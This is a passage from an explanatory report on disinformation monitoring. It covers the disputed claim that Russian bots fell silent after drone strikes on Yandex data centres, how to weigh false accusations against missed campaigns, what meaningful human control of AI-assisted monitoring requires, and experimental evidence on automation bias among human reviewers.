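| 8 | Sasovo stops working | 660 |
| 9 | Kaluga partly damaged | 2,231 |
| 10 | None | 4,585 |
| 11 | Vladimir stops working | 4,711 |
| 12 | None | 2,704 |

A fall of 84% in one day is hard to dismiss. A few prolific accounts cannot explain it, because the number of active accounts fell by almost as much, from 1,526 to 258. According to *На що вплинули удари по дата-центрах російського Яндексу*, the Center concluded only that strikes can disrupt automated networks and that the effect may be large but short.

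Still, the study covered only seven days, two of them before the first strike, which is too little to show how much these accounts normally vary. Nobody has established that they ran on Yandex's servers or worked for one organisation. A fault in collecting the posts would produce the same pattern. Counting messages from ordinary Ukrainian accounts on the same days could rule that out. The number of messages was back above its earlier level by 10 October, when Yandex was still repairing the damage. The operators may have moved to other servers, or they may never have depended on Yandex.

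A later Ukrainian study makes the timing less clear. In *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?*, Vivdych (2026) reports that the research group CAT-UA found "indirect signs of a partial dip", with pro-Kremlin messaging falling on three of the five topics it tracked. The falls came on 8 and 11 October, but 11 October was the busiest day of the week in the Center's data. The two studies agree only about 8 October, though different topics and accounts could explain the disagreement. The strikes may have briefly interrupted some networks, but the chart that started the story is not evidence for or against this.

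Supporters of the AfD, Trump and the Palestinians had all seen strangers cite the strikes as proof that people like them were Russian bots. Heer (2026), in *Evidence Does Not Show Decreased Russian Propaganda After Ukrainian Strikes*, points out that blaming online hostility on foreign propaganda also makes it harder to confront the platforms that reward that hostility and the neighbours who produce it.

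### Which mistakes better software would fix

In both the Yandex and X cases, people measured one thing and drew conclusions about another. X could reduce its errors with software that recognises traffic from foreign SIM cards and leaves the country blank when the signals conflict. Better software would not have prevented the Yandex error, because Cloudflare counted web requests correctly and people then used that count to draw conclusions about social media accounts.

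Hamilton 68's accounts were described in ways that their definition didn't support. The Alliance defined them as a mixed group, but the heading labelled them Russian influence operations, and newspapers called them Russian bots. The same thing could happen to the EU diplomatic service's "state-aligned" channels, which it already counts as covert. A program could print the definition beside every chart, but headline writers could still leave it out. A plainer name would do more, and fewer senators would have cited the dashboard if it had been called "600 accounts that often share Russian themes".

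Better software can help most when investigators have found a real network but named the wrong actor behind it. With it, a platform can compare log-ins, devices and payments across far more accounts than a person can. Twitter corrected the Venezuelan mistake by continuing to investigate after it had published. But software needs the relevant records. In Romania, the information about the Liberal Party's money came from the tax authority, and analysis of TikTok would not have revealed it.

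The hardest mistake to prevent is accepting a plausible story too early. In *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, DiResta (2026) describes the Yandex claim as a real event and an authentic chart, with a large leap from the chart to the conclusion. The story was attractive because Russia does run fake accounts, the timing fitted and many people wanted it to be true. Platforms' restrictions on data also made it harder to check. A language model could have quickly explained what the chart counted, using Cloudflare's public documentation, but people who felt they already understood the chart had no reason to ask. Software can add the previous month's figures to a graph by default, which would reveal an ordinary weekly fall or an unfinished day. But it can also turn a hunch into a professional-looking chart within seconds, so false stories may now come with better graphics.

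America 2.0 used a simple defence that needs no new technology. It listed in advance the evidence that would change its low rating of the Yandex claim, including a platform's report tying a named operation to the outage, or counts of known accounts checked against normal weekly swings. The Center's study, published three days after that rating, supplied the counts but too few weeks of data to check them against. Writing down the test beforehand would make it easier to see what the study added and what was still missing.

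### Campaigns that monitors missed or cleared

Caution can also do harm. On 20 July 2017, Facebook told CNN that it had seen no evidence of Russian actors buying advertisements in connection with the 2016 election. Less than seven weeks later, it disclosed that about 470 fake accounts and pages, probably run from Russia, had spent roughly $100,000 on advertisements. It later estimated that as many as 126 million Americans might have seen posts from the Internet Research Agency's pages. Facebook may have honestly described what it knew in July, but readers could easily take "no evidence" to mean that the company had looked thoroughly and found nothing.

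Monitors can also miss a campaign because they are watching other actors. In June 2024, Reuters revealed that the US military had run a secret campaign in the Philippines during the pandemic to discredit China's Sinovac vaccine. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that posed as Filipinos. X removed them after Reuters asked about them, roughly three years after the campaign ended. A senior American defence official acknowledged that the military had disparaged the vaccine. Nobody knows how many people refused vaccination because of the campaign, but Sinovac was the first vaccine widely available in the country, so even a small effect could have led to deaths.

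A false attribution can help to hide a real campaign, as it did in the Yandex case. While people were celebrating the bots' silence, LetsData was watching a Russia-linked network that had earlier imitated the German newspaper Die Welt. The network had moved on to a fake version of the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform, with stories about mobilisation. A Ukrainian who believed the bots had gone would have had less reason to check whether the site was genuine.

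### Weighing one mistake against the other

A wrongful attribution harms more than the person or group it names. It gives the real operator more time and misdirects investigators. A wrongly accused government can also cite its true denial to dispute a later accusation that is correct. Someone might even provoke a false alarm to make later accusations easier to dispute. When a campaign is missed, its audience remains deceived and its operator can continue.

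A monitor can compare the two with a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that an attribution is right, *F* the harm of acting on it if it is false, and *M* the harm of failing to act if it is true. Acting does less expected harm when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false accusation and a missed campaign would do equal harm, the monitor needs to be more than 50% confident to make an accusation. If the false accusation would do nine times as much harm, the monitor needs to be more than 90% confident. A mistaken private warning to a platform's investigators does little harm, so a fairly weak suspicion is enough to justify one, but publishing a name needs much better evidence.

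The formula assumes that the monitor must either act or do nothing, but there is usually an option in between. Twitter could have published the 228 accounts as a deceptive network and said it had not established who ran it. The Romanian court had less room, because the run-off was two days away and the potential harms were very large on both sides. When *F* and *M* are both very large, their ratio may still be close to even, and the formula could then recommend cancelling an election at 51%. It counts the harm of a wrong decision but leaves out the value to voters of being able to see why the court made it.

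## What it means for human judgement to stay in charge

The formula for weighing mistakes shows how confident a monitor needs to be, but someone has to decide how bad each mistake would be and answer for that decision. Organisations that use AI often promise that a person will do this. That promise can mean very different things, and many of the terms for distinguishing them come from the debate about weapons that select their own targets.

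### In, on and out of the loop

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by how much people are involved. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it selects and attacks targets by itself, but an operator watches and can override it. With humans out of the loop, it needs no human input. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article on the Polish legal site In Principle, describes another arrangement from the EU's ethics guidelines, in which a human in command supervises from a higher level and decides when to use the system.

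Suppose a platform's software looks for fake accounts before an election. An analyst is in the loop if the software cannot close an account until the analyst agrees. The analyst is on the loop if the software closes accounts by itself while the analyst follows a log and can reopen them. If nobody follows the log, people are out of the loop. The manager who chose to use the software for this election is in command, even if they never look at an account.

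A person's place in a process does not reliably show how much control that person has. Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because human supervision of them was so limited. The phrase "in the loop" nevertheless appears in official policy, including an American rule, quoted in *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), against using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear weapons.

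### Meaningful human control

The stronger term, meaningful human control, comes from Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) called for international law to require such control over every individual attack. A later background paper (Article 36, 2016) derived the idea from two premises: that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not substantially control the attack. The word "meaningful" sets a threshold for how much control is enough but leaves its exact position to negotiation.

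People soon began to drop the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that this left it unclear whether they wanted control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. The difference matters because Article 36 feared that militaries would stretch the idea of "an attack" until one approval covered a long operation over a wide area. Monitoring has the same problem, since an analyst who approves the removal of "a network" of 400 accounts may be accusing 400 people in a single decision.

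In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define meaningful human control precisely. They adapted a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions to cover actions that people carry out through machines. Their account has two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and relevant facts, and would behave differently if these were different. Software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies failed to do this. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. A detector could find Russian accounts in the same way, by flagging everyone who complains about Ukrainian corruption. It might score well on a test in which only the Russian accounts complained,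 and then flag a blogger in Kharkiv who made the same complaint.

Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could easily happen in a monitoring unit if the supplier's engineers know that the software misreads satire, the editor who signs the report does not, and each assumes the other has dealt with the software's errors.

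On this account, a person does not always have to approve the final step, because people can also control a system through its design and through rules about where to use it. Human control does not make a system good, since a government that used accurate software to find and punish its critics could satisfy both conditions.

### Four conditions for real control

Tracking and tracing are hard for a monitoring unit to check directly. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus instead on what the person overseeing a system needs: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. In practice, someone reviewing accusations needs authority to refuse, access to the underlying evidence, competence and time.

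Human reviewers need authority in practice as well as in their job descriptions. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally override it, but *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the EU institutions' data protection supervisor (EDPS), reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Sterz and colleagues call choices that make no difference "pseudo-options". An analyst's review offers only a pseudo-option if the press release goes out at noon whatever the review finds. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, people overseeing high-risk systems should be able to override them.

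Lack of choice also affects how responsible people feel. In an experiment with a simulated drone, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their own actions and the crash. If an organisation gives its final reviewer no real power, that person may therefore sign off on results without feeling responsible for them.

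Access to evidence means being able to read the posts in their original language, with their dates, and see why the software linked the accounts. A reviewer who sees just the software's conclusions, such as a score of 0.87 and a network diagram, can only decide whether to trust it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports that officers using AI to select military targets approved some in as little as twenty seconds, mainly confirming a demographic characteristic without examining how the system had classified the person.

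*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, sets a demanding standard of competence. A reviewer should be able to do the task without the machine and should practise doing so. In monitoring, an analyst who cannot read Romanian would not have the last word on whether a Romanian post is sarcastic. Nor would a fluent Romanian speaker who doesn't know what a shared server address can prove have the last word on an attribution that relies on one.

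Time is the easiest of the four to calculate. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 24,400 of a million accounts. At twenty seconds each, one person could approve the whole list in about 136 hours. At twenty minutes each, which is not long for reading an account's history, it would take more than 8,000 hours, or about five years for one analyst. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends automating decisions that cannot wait for a proper review, within preset limits, rather than putting them in an approval queue. That is more honest than a rushed review, but it is better to make fewer public accusations than to automate them.

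Reviewers who can refuse under these conditions may still not want to. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019), officials could in theory override automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because of targets that rewarded volume. A monitoring firm whose client expects to hear about Russian interference gives its analysts a similar incentive, so it should not judge them by how many campaigns they find.

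### A proposed alert system

*Human-AI Collaboration in Cognitive Warfare*, by Kosack and Krüger of the German Aerospace Center, is the most detailed attempt to apply meaningful human control to disinformation monitoring. It proposes a Disinformation Monitoring and Alert System that would warn NATO and its members of campaigns early enough for them to respond. The system is a theoretical concept that nobody has built.

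| Step | What would happen | Who would control it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection | Crawlers and fake-news detectors tag suspicious items on chosen subjects, such as an election | Software |
| 2. Background | Software adds usernames, locations, times and other data about the tagged items | Software |
| 3. Pattern recognition | Software looks for a set combination of topics, timing, account details and possible links to hostile governments | Software and a person, who can redirect the search |
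| 4. Decision | The items either count as a campaign or do not | A person |
| 5. No campaign | The process starts again without an alert | Software |
| 6. Campaign | An alert goes out, and authorities outside the system choose a response | Software sends the alert |

Kosack and Krüger want people at steps 3 and 4 partly because an opponent could stage activity just to set off false alarms in a fully automated system. If this happened often enough, officials would stop trusting the system and might ignore a warning about a real campaign. Kosack and Krüger expect an experienced operator to notice when supposed propaganda makes little effort to persuade anyone.

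The other weakness comes from the system's settings. Its designers would tend to focus on the countries, languages and subjects they associate with known adversaries, so the system would be more likely to miss a campaign from elsewhere. At step 3, the operator could therefore search neglected regions and subjects. Sudden events, such as the death of a political leader, would also be hard for software trained on older data to interpret.

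The operator would need daily briefings, experience in international politics and a good knowledge of the software's faults. Kosack and Krüger warn about "rubber-stamping", when a hurried operator approves results without checking them, and about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine despite contrary evidence.

Their main reason for human control is the security of the system, and they describe responsibility and morality as "more of a by-product". This priority is understandable for a military warning system, but an innocent person whose account fits the pattern depends on that responsibility and morality for protection.

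### What the reviewer never sees

Kosack and Krüger say that steps 1 and 2 can run automatically without endangering the system's reliability. This is the least convincing part of the design, because the person at step 4 can reject a false alarm but cannot catch a campaign that step 1 failed to tag.

Suppose the system reads 1,000,000 posts, of which 1,000 belong to a campaign. It tags 20,000 posts, including 600 from the campaign. Even a reviewer who judges every tagged post correctly can find only 60% of the campaign's posts. The other 400 are among the 980,000 posts that nobody looks at, so the record of the review would show no mistakes.

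A small random sample of the discarded posts would probably miss the problem. Campaign posts make up only 0.04% of the discards, so a random sample of 1,000 would include none about two times in three. The analyst would need to draw about 7,300 for a 95% chance of seeing even one. Sampling posts that only just missed the cut-off, and posts in languages the software handles badly, would be more efficient. Tips from journalists and local groups also help, because they do not pass through the filter. The operator's power to redirect the search at step 3 is useful only if checks or tips like these show where to look.

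An optional part of the design could also bypass the human reviewer. Kosack and Krüger suggest that the system could report tagged items to platforms for early deletion. Tagging happens at step 1, before the software has assessed intent or organisation and before anyone has reviewed the result. If platforms trusted these reports, they could delete people's posts without anyone at the monitoring unit having taken part in the decision.

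Language models can now search live news while they work, and can read far more of it than an analyst can. This weakens Kosack and Krüger's argument that an operator can learn the day's news much faster than an AI system can receive new data. People still have an advantage with information that is not online. An analyst can telephone a town hall to ask whether a protest took place, or hear from a colleague that a supposed front organisation is a real charity. A model that relies on live search may also find a campaign's own fake news sites and treat them as confirmation.

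Staged activity is a harder problem than the proposal suggests, since language models make it easy to add convincing detail. Many false alarms would also use up the reviewer's time, so human review would offer little protection.

### The reviewer who never disagrees

An analyst might review 2,000 recommendations to name an account as part of an influence operation and approve them all, despite having the authority to refuse any of them. Her employer might then present this record as proof that the software is excellent and that a human checks its work.

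Her record of approving every recommendation would look the same whether the software was excellent and she reviewed its work carefully, or she never opened the files. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing such a record with the software's error rate, which would help distinguish the two. If separate checks show that 5% of the recommendations are wrong, she has approved about 100 mistakes. If only one in 10,000 is wrong, a careful reviewer would probably have found nothing to reject.

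Error rates are hard to measure when so few accounts have a known status. A better test, based on the tracking condition, is whether the reviewer would have refused if the evidence had been different. Her employer can check this by occasionally giving her a recommendation it knows to be wrong, at a stage where the error can't harm anyone outside. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes planted anomalies of this kind. If she rejects them, there is much more reason to trust her 2,000 approvals.

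Requiring analysts to disagree with the AI more often would be a mistake. An analyst with a quota of rejections could meet it by rejecting every twentieth case at random. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that a high correction rate does not necessarily indicate good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well.

### Which decisions must stay human

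A person cannot approve every step of AI-assisted monitoring, and trying to would take time from the important ones. The best way to decide which steps need approval is to consider what would happen if an error went unnoticed. A bad translation in an analyst's folder does no harm until someone relies on it, whereas a false accusation does harm as soon as it is published, and a correction will not reach everyone who read it.

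| Decision | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|
| Collecting, translating, grouping and counting posts | Software, with people checking samples |
| Warning that a story is spreading, without naming accounts | Software, with a person on the loop |
| Ranking accounts for investigation | Software, with a person on the loop |
| Choosing subjects, filters and thresholds | A person in command |
| Naming a state or organisation as responsible | A person in the loop |
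| Naming a private person | Two people in the loop, working independently |
| Asking a platform to remove accounts | A person in the loop for each account |
| Publishing findings | A person in the loop who has read the final text |

For some routine work, the software can refer a decision to a person only when it is unsure. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a program proposes a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one label, the program applies it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This could work well for sorting posts by narrative. The probability is reliable only while new posts resemble those used to test the program, so a unit should check it again when a new subject or language appears.

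Choosing a threshold is a human decision too, and the manager who approves it should see how many innocent people the software is likely to flag. Just Security similarly describes human control as a series of judgements by designers, commanders and operators throughout a system's life.

Naming a state or organisation requires an estimate of who was responsible, but someone also has to judge the two harms in the formula and choose between "run by" and "aligned with". Naming a private person should require a second reviewer, because private people usually have no press office and little money for lawyers. The EDPS checklist recommends independent review by more than one person for any decision with a high impact on someone's rights. The second reviewer should reach a conclusion before seeing the first reviewer's.

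A person needs to review removal requests before they are sent, because the platform may assume that the sender has already checked the accounts. Software could still send the platform leads to investigate, as long as they are clearly marked as unreviewed. Even after someone has approved every name, a person needs to decide separately whether to publish, because a headline or chart can implicate people whom the text does not.

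### If the machine is more accurate

A good objection to keeping human judgement in charge is that a more accurate machine should make the decision. If software wrongly accuses fewer people than analysts do, insisting on a human decision harms more innocent people for the sake of a principle. The engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified a related problem in a 1983 paper that the EDPS quotes. Employers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working.

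Human review can be worthwhile even when it makes the system less accurate, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose software recommends 1,000 accusations and 950 are right. A reviewer stops 20 of the 50 false ones but also blocks 40 of the true ones. The total number of mistakes rises from 50 to 70, but the number of false accusations falls from 50 to 30. The review is worthwhile if a false accusation does more than twice as much harm as a missed one. If the reviewer had stopped only two false accusations and blocked the same 40 true ones, a false accusation would have to do more than twenty times as much harm to justify the review, so the unit should find a better reviewer.

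Nobody has yet shown that software is more accurate than people at attribution. Tseng and colleagues tested their agent only on recognising techniques. Good evidence may come, and it would be a reason to rely much more on the software's findings.

Better technology would not settle who should make the accusation. Article 36 argues that the laws of war apply to people, whatever a weapon's technical abilities, because people have to make the legal judgement and answer for it. An accusation of running an influence operation is much less serious than an attack, but a person still has to answer for it, because a program cannot be dismissed or taken to court.

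The person who makes the final decision should still defer to better evidence. If software has reliably shown that two websites share a tracking code, an analyst should not reject the match on a hunch. The analyst's job is to decide whether the match is enough evidence to name the owner. As the software improves, analysts can spend more of their time on that question.

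## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

A reviewer who has the authority, evidence, competence and time to overrule a machine may still agree with it when it is wrong. Suppose software wrongly flags a Moldovan teacher as part of a Russian network. A reviewer with a quota to meet approves the flag without opening the file. This is rubber-stamping, because the reviewer makes no judgement. A more careful colleague reads the teacher's posts and sees that they are mostly about school budgets, but still approves the flag, assuming that a score of 0.93 must have some basis. This is automation bias, because the colleague makes a judgement but gives the machine's output too much weight. A longer deadline might stop the rubber-stamping without reducing the automation bias.

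Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish two kinds of automation bias in *What is Human in Judgment?*. People make errors of commission when they follow a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

### The older evidence

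Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that people could not reliably do what these policies asked of them, and that the promise of oversight therefore made faulty algorithms look safe. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they use an algorithm.

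Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores). But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. This gap was slightly larger (0.27) when the task was to choose between fixed options, as a reviewer does.

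The results depended a lot on whether people or the AI were better at the task. In one experiment, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, a task fairly close to spotting fake accounts. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. When the task involved photographs of birds, an AI that was also right 73% of the time helped people improve from 81% to 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

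Their update on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the first analysis, and the pattern is the same. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, they did worse by 0.35 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents searched the literature and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong. The averages also count every mistake equally, which a monitoring unit may not want to do.

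Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested automation bias more directly in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. When the advice came from an AI, people who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of switching, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Some of the advice was correct, so switching was not always a mistake, but a short introduction to AI could plausibly make a reviewer easier to sway.

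Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The study tested for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where people could check the answer by eye. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. The estimates rise to about 8% and 18% when only the rounds with wrong advice are counted. Training may explain the difference, although the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the easier rounds with AI advice. This is weak evidence of distrust because, judging by the number of rounds, the figure appears to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

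### Explanations that persuade when they are wrong

Language models can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which explanations made 308 people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

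In a fact-checking study, *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people, none recruited for expertise, eight claims with an AI's verdict on each. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research, and they used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones. Written explanations made no clear difference to these rates, but 83% of participants opened every piece of evidence without an explanation, compared with 55% to 57% with one.

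In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) came closer to isolating what misleads people. They had people check sentences written by Google's Gemini model, with different kinds of help from a fact-checking AI. The main comparison used the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident. Where the AI's verdict was right, people were correct 71% of the time without help and about 85% of the time when they saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. Where the AI was wrong, seeing its reasoning and verdict made people significantly less accurate. People who saw only the search results and quotations the AI had found were correct 79% of the time where it was right, and did no worse than unaided people where it was wrong.

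*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that resembles content review. The researchers asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on a mock social network and choose the legal provision that each post broke. One AI assistant suggested a single provision and justified it, while another gave arguments for and against several provisions. The researchers deliberately made each assistant wrong on one of the two illegal posts that a participant saw.

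When the assistant was wrong, 46% of people who saw a single suggestion chose the right provision, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments on both sides. When it was right, the figures were 87% and 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The median decision took 204 seconds with a single suggestion and 236 with the arguments, a short delay for so many fewer errors. The most harmful mistakes were near misses, in which the assistant chose a provision closely related to the right one. In disinformation monitoring, a near miss might be mistaking a sincere sympathiser for part of a campaign because they share its stories and post at the same hours.

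Reviewers who work through a model's translations can also rely too much on its confident wording. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people relied on about 65% of the answers that models had worded confidently. Newer models make fewer mistakes than the ones in that study, but this won't necessarily make reviewers more alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

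Most of these participants were online workers with little stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field. Professional analysts would therefore probably do better than the people in these experiments, but none of the experiments tested professionals who investigate influence campaigns.

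### What a reviewer does to the list

In the earlier example, a detector flagged 24,400 accounts, of which only 4,500 belonged to the influence operation. One reviewer spending three minutes on each flagged account would need 1,220 hours, or about eight months of full-time work.

Suppose a strict reviewer removes 80% of the 19,900 false flags and keeps 95% of the true ones. That leaves 4,275 true flags and 3,980 false ones, so precision rises from 18% to about 52%. A lenient reviewer who removes 20% of the false flags and keeps 99% of the true ones would leave 4,455 true flags and 15,920 false ones, so precision would reach only about 22% after the same 1,220 hours of review.

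The table adds three reviewers who behave like the average participants in the experiments. The comparison is rough because those participants judged claims and posts, and asking for more research is not the same as clearing an account.

| Reviewer | True flags kept | False flags removed | Precision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 80% | 52% |
| Lenient | 99% | 20% | 22% |
| Like Warren and colleagues' participants | 73% | 64% | 32% |
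| Like Sekwenz and colleagues' participants with a single suggestion | 87% | 46% | 27% |
| Like Sekwenz and colleagues' participants with arguments on both sides | 82% | 74% | 42% |

Almost half the people on even the strict reviewer's list are innocent, so the list is not fit to publish. To reach 90% precision while keeping 95% of the correct flags, a reviewer would have to remove nearly 98% of the incorrect ones. None of the experiments suggests that one person spending three minutes on each account could do this.

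### An AI assistant in a security centre

The closest evidence from a real workplace comes from a university's security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts about possible network break-ins. Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months at the centre for *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) and built an AI assistant that gathered evidence on an alert and drafted a report. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts they chose between April and July 2026, and signed the final reports themselves.

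The analysts used some or all of the draft text in 91% of cases. They were more selective about the draft's conclusions, keeping its verdict in 67% of cases and its recommendation in 69%. On 34 alerts they deleted the proposed action and recommended none, though they usually kept most of the investigation. The analysts were therefore not rubber-stamping the drafts, and a monitoring unit cannot measure deference by counting how much AI-written text remains in its reports.

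In all seven cases where the assistant and the analyst flatly disagreed, the assistant called the activity malicious and the analyst called it benign. Banstola and colleagues considered one of these a clear error by the assistant. The alert's background notes linked to known malware, and the assistant wrote as though it had found that malware on the computer. The other six were judgement calls, and in four of them the firewall had already blocked the traffic.

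Local knowledge explained many of the smaller differences. The assistant was uncertain about 40 alerts, and the analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same tunnelling service, which makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Such a tunnel looks suspicious in isolation, but the analysts knew that students often set one up.

Nobody independently reinvestigated the alerts, so the study measures agreement better than accuracy. This matters most for the 38 alerts that the assistant called benign. The published counts imply that the analysts agreed with every one. They may have been right each time, but any real break-in that the assistant missed would be among these alerts. The data also include only the inventions that the analysts noticed. They caught one, a web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, when one of them asked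 where it had come from.

For 26 alerts, the analyst deleted the assistant's statement of uncertainty before filing the report. The analyst probably knew enough to settle the question in some of these cases. But deleting "possibly" from an attribution report can turn a lead into an accusation, and the reader cannot tell that the word was removed.

These habits probably carry over to disinformation work, since analysts there also face long queues of mostly innocent cases and receive drafts that are easier to edit than to write. The good judgement may not carry over, because security analysts can look up which device used an address and who owns it, but there is seldom a register of who controls an anonymous Telegram channel. The security analysts also knew their own campus, while a monitoring analyst may be judging people in a town they have never visited. The assistant was also an unofficial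 experiment, and Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made its users more cautious than they would be with software their managers had approved.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer has fairly good support. In earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this reduced over-reliance on the AI. But everyone in the aircraft experiments answered first, and some still switched to the wrong answer. Hiding the AI's answer is also hard in monitoring, because the queue contains only accounts the software has flagged as suspicious. A unit could add ordinary accounts to the queue so that an account's presence there reveals less.

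The DeepMind experiments suggest that showing the evidence without the verdict is promising, but the benefit may not last. As Jain and colleagues' participants gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75% to 83%, and the evidence then stopped helping them. On the hardest sentences, the version with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no help. An interface that helps new analysts could therefore make experienced ones less accurate.

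A second independent analyst could make the list of flagged accounts much more accurate. If an equally strict colleague checks the 8,255 accounts that the first reviewer kept, and the unit keeps only those that pass both reviews, about 4,061 true flags and 796 false ones remain. The second review takes another 413 hours and raises precision from 52% to about 84%. With two lenient reviewers, precision would be only 26%.

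This calculation assumes that the two people make unrelated mistakes. If the same enthusiastic fan club fools both of them, the second review adds little, and if they make exactly the same mistakes, precision stays at 52%. Jain and colleagues provide some evidence that independent opinions help. In their first experiment, individuals were right about 75% of the time, while the majority view of the people who rated each sentence was right 81% of the time. But each sentence usually had five or six raters, so this is only indirect support for adding one colleague.

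Planted test cases have the least direct evidence, because none of these experiments tested whether they make reviewers more careful. But Sekwenz and colleagues' deliberate errors show that planted cases can measure how often people follow bad advice. Even 20 planted false flags would usually be enough to distinguish the strict reviewer, who should catch about 16, from the lenient one, who should catch about four. The test set needs to include plausible false accusations, because a reviewer who rejects absurd ones may still accept these.

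The case for lower caseloads is also mostly indirect. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people were three or four percentage points more likely to switch in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined time pressure with hidden features of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checking an AI's labels corrected its mistakes less often when a correction took extra effort. A reviewer with three minutes per account has a similar reason to agree with the AI if clearing someone requires a written justification and approving takes one click.

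Software that is better at identifying its own doubtful cases can reduce the number people need to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems with almost equal accuracy. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39% of one system's cases but only 30% of the other's. Jain and colleagues got their best result by letting the AI judge the sentences it was confident about and sending the other 15% to people, who saw its evidence but not its verdict. This combination was right 91% of the time, compared with 88% for the AI alone.

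A unit that accuses people should not copy that arrangement exactly, because nobody would check the software's high-confidence accusations. It can still use the software's ranking to choose fewer accounts to review. The same 1,220 hours would allow 20 minutes for each of 3,660 accounts, or 15% of the list. The unit would miss some real members of the operation among the other 20,740, but it would not have to accuse anyone after a three-minute review.

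## Transparency: what to disclose, and to whom

In the earlier example, two strict reviewers working one after the other would still leave about 800 innocent accounts on the list. With the right information, people outside the monitoring unit might find some of those mistakes. Transparency means giving a defined audience the information it needs to understand and check an analysis. A unit can publish a great deal and still fail at this, for instance if it says that it uses AI but not how often the AI is wrong.

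### What each audience needs

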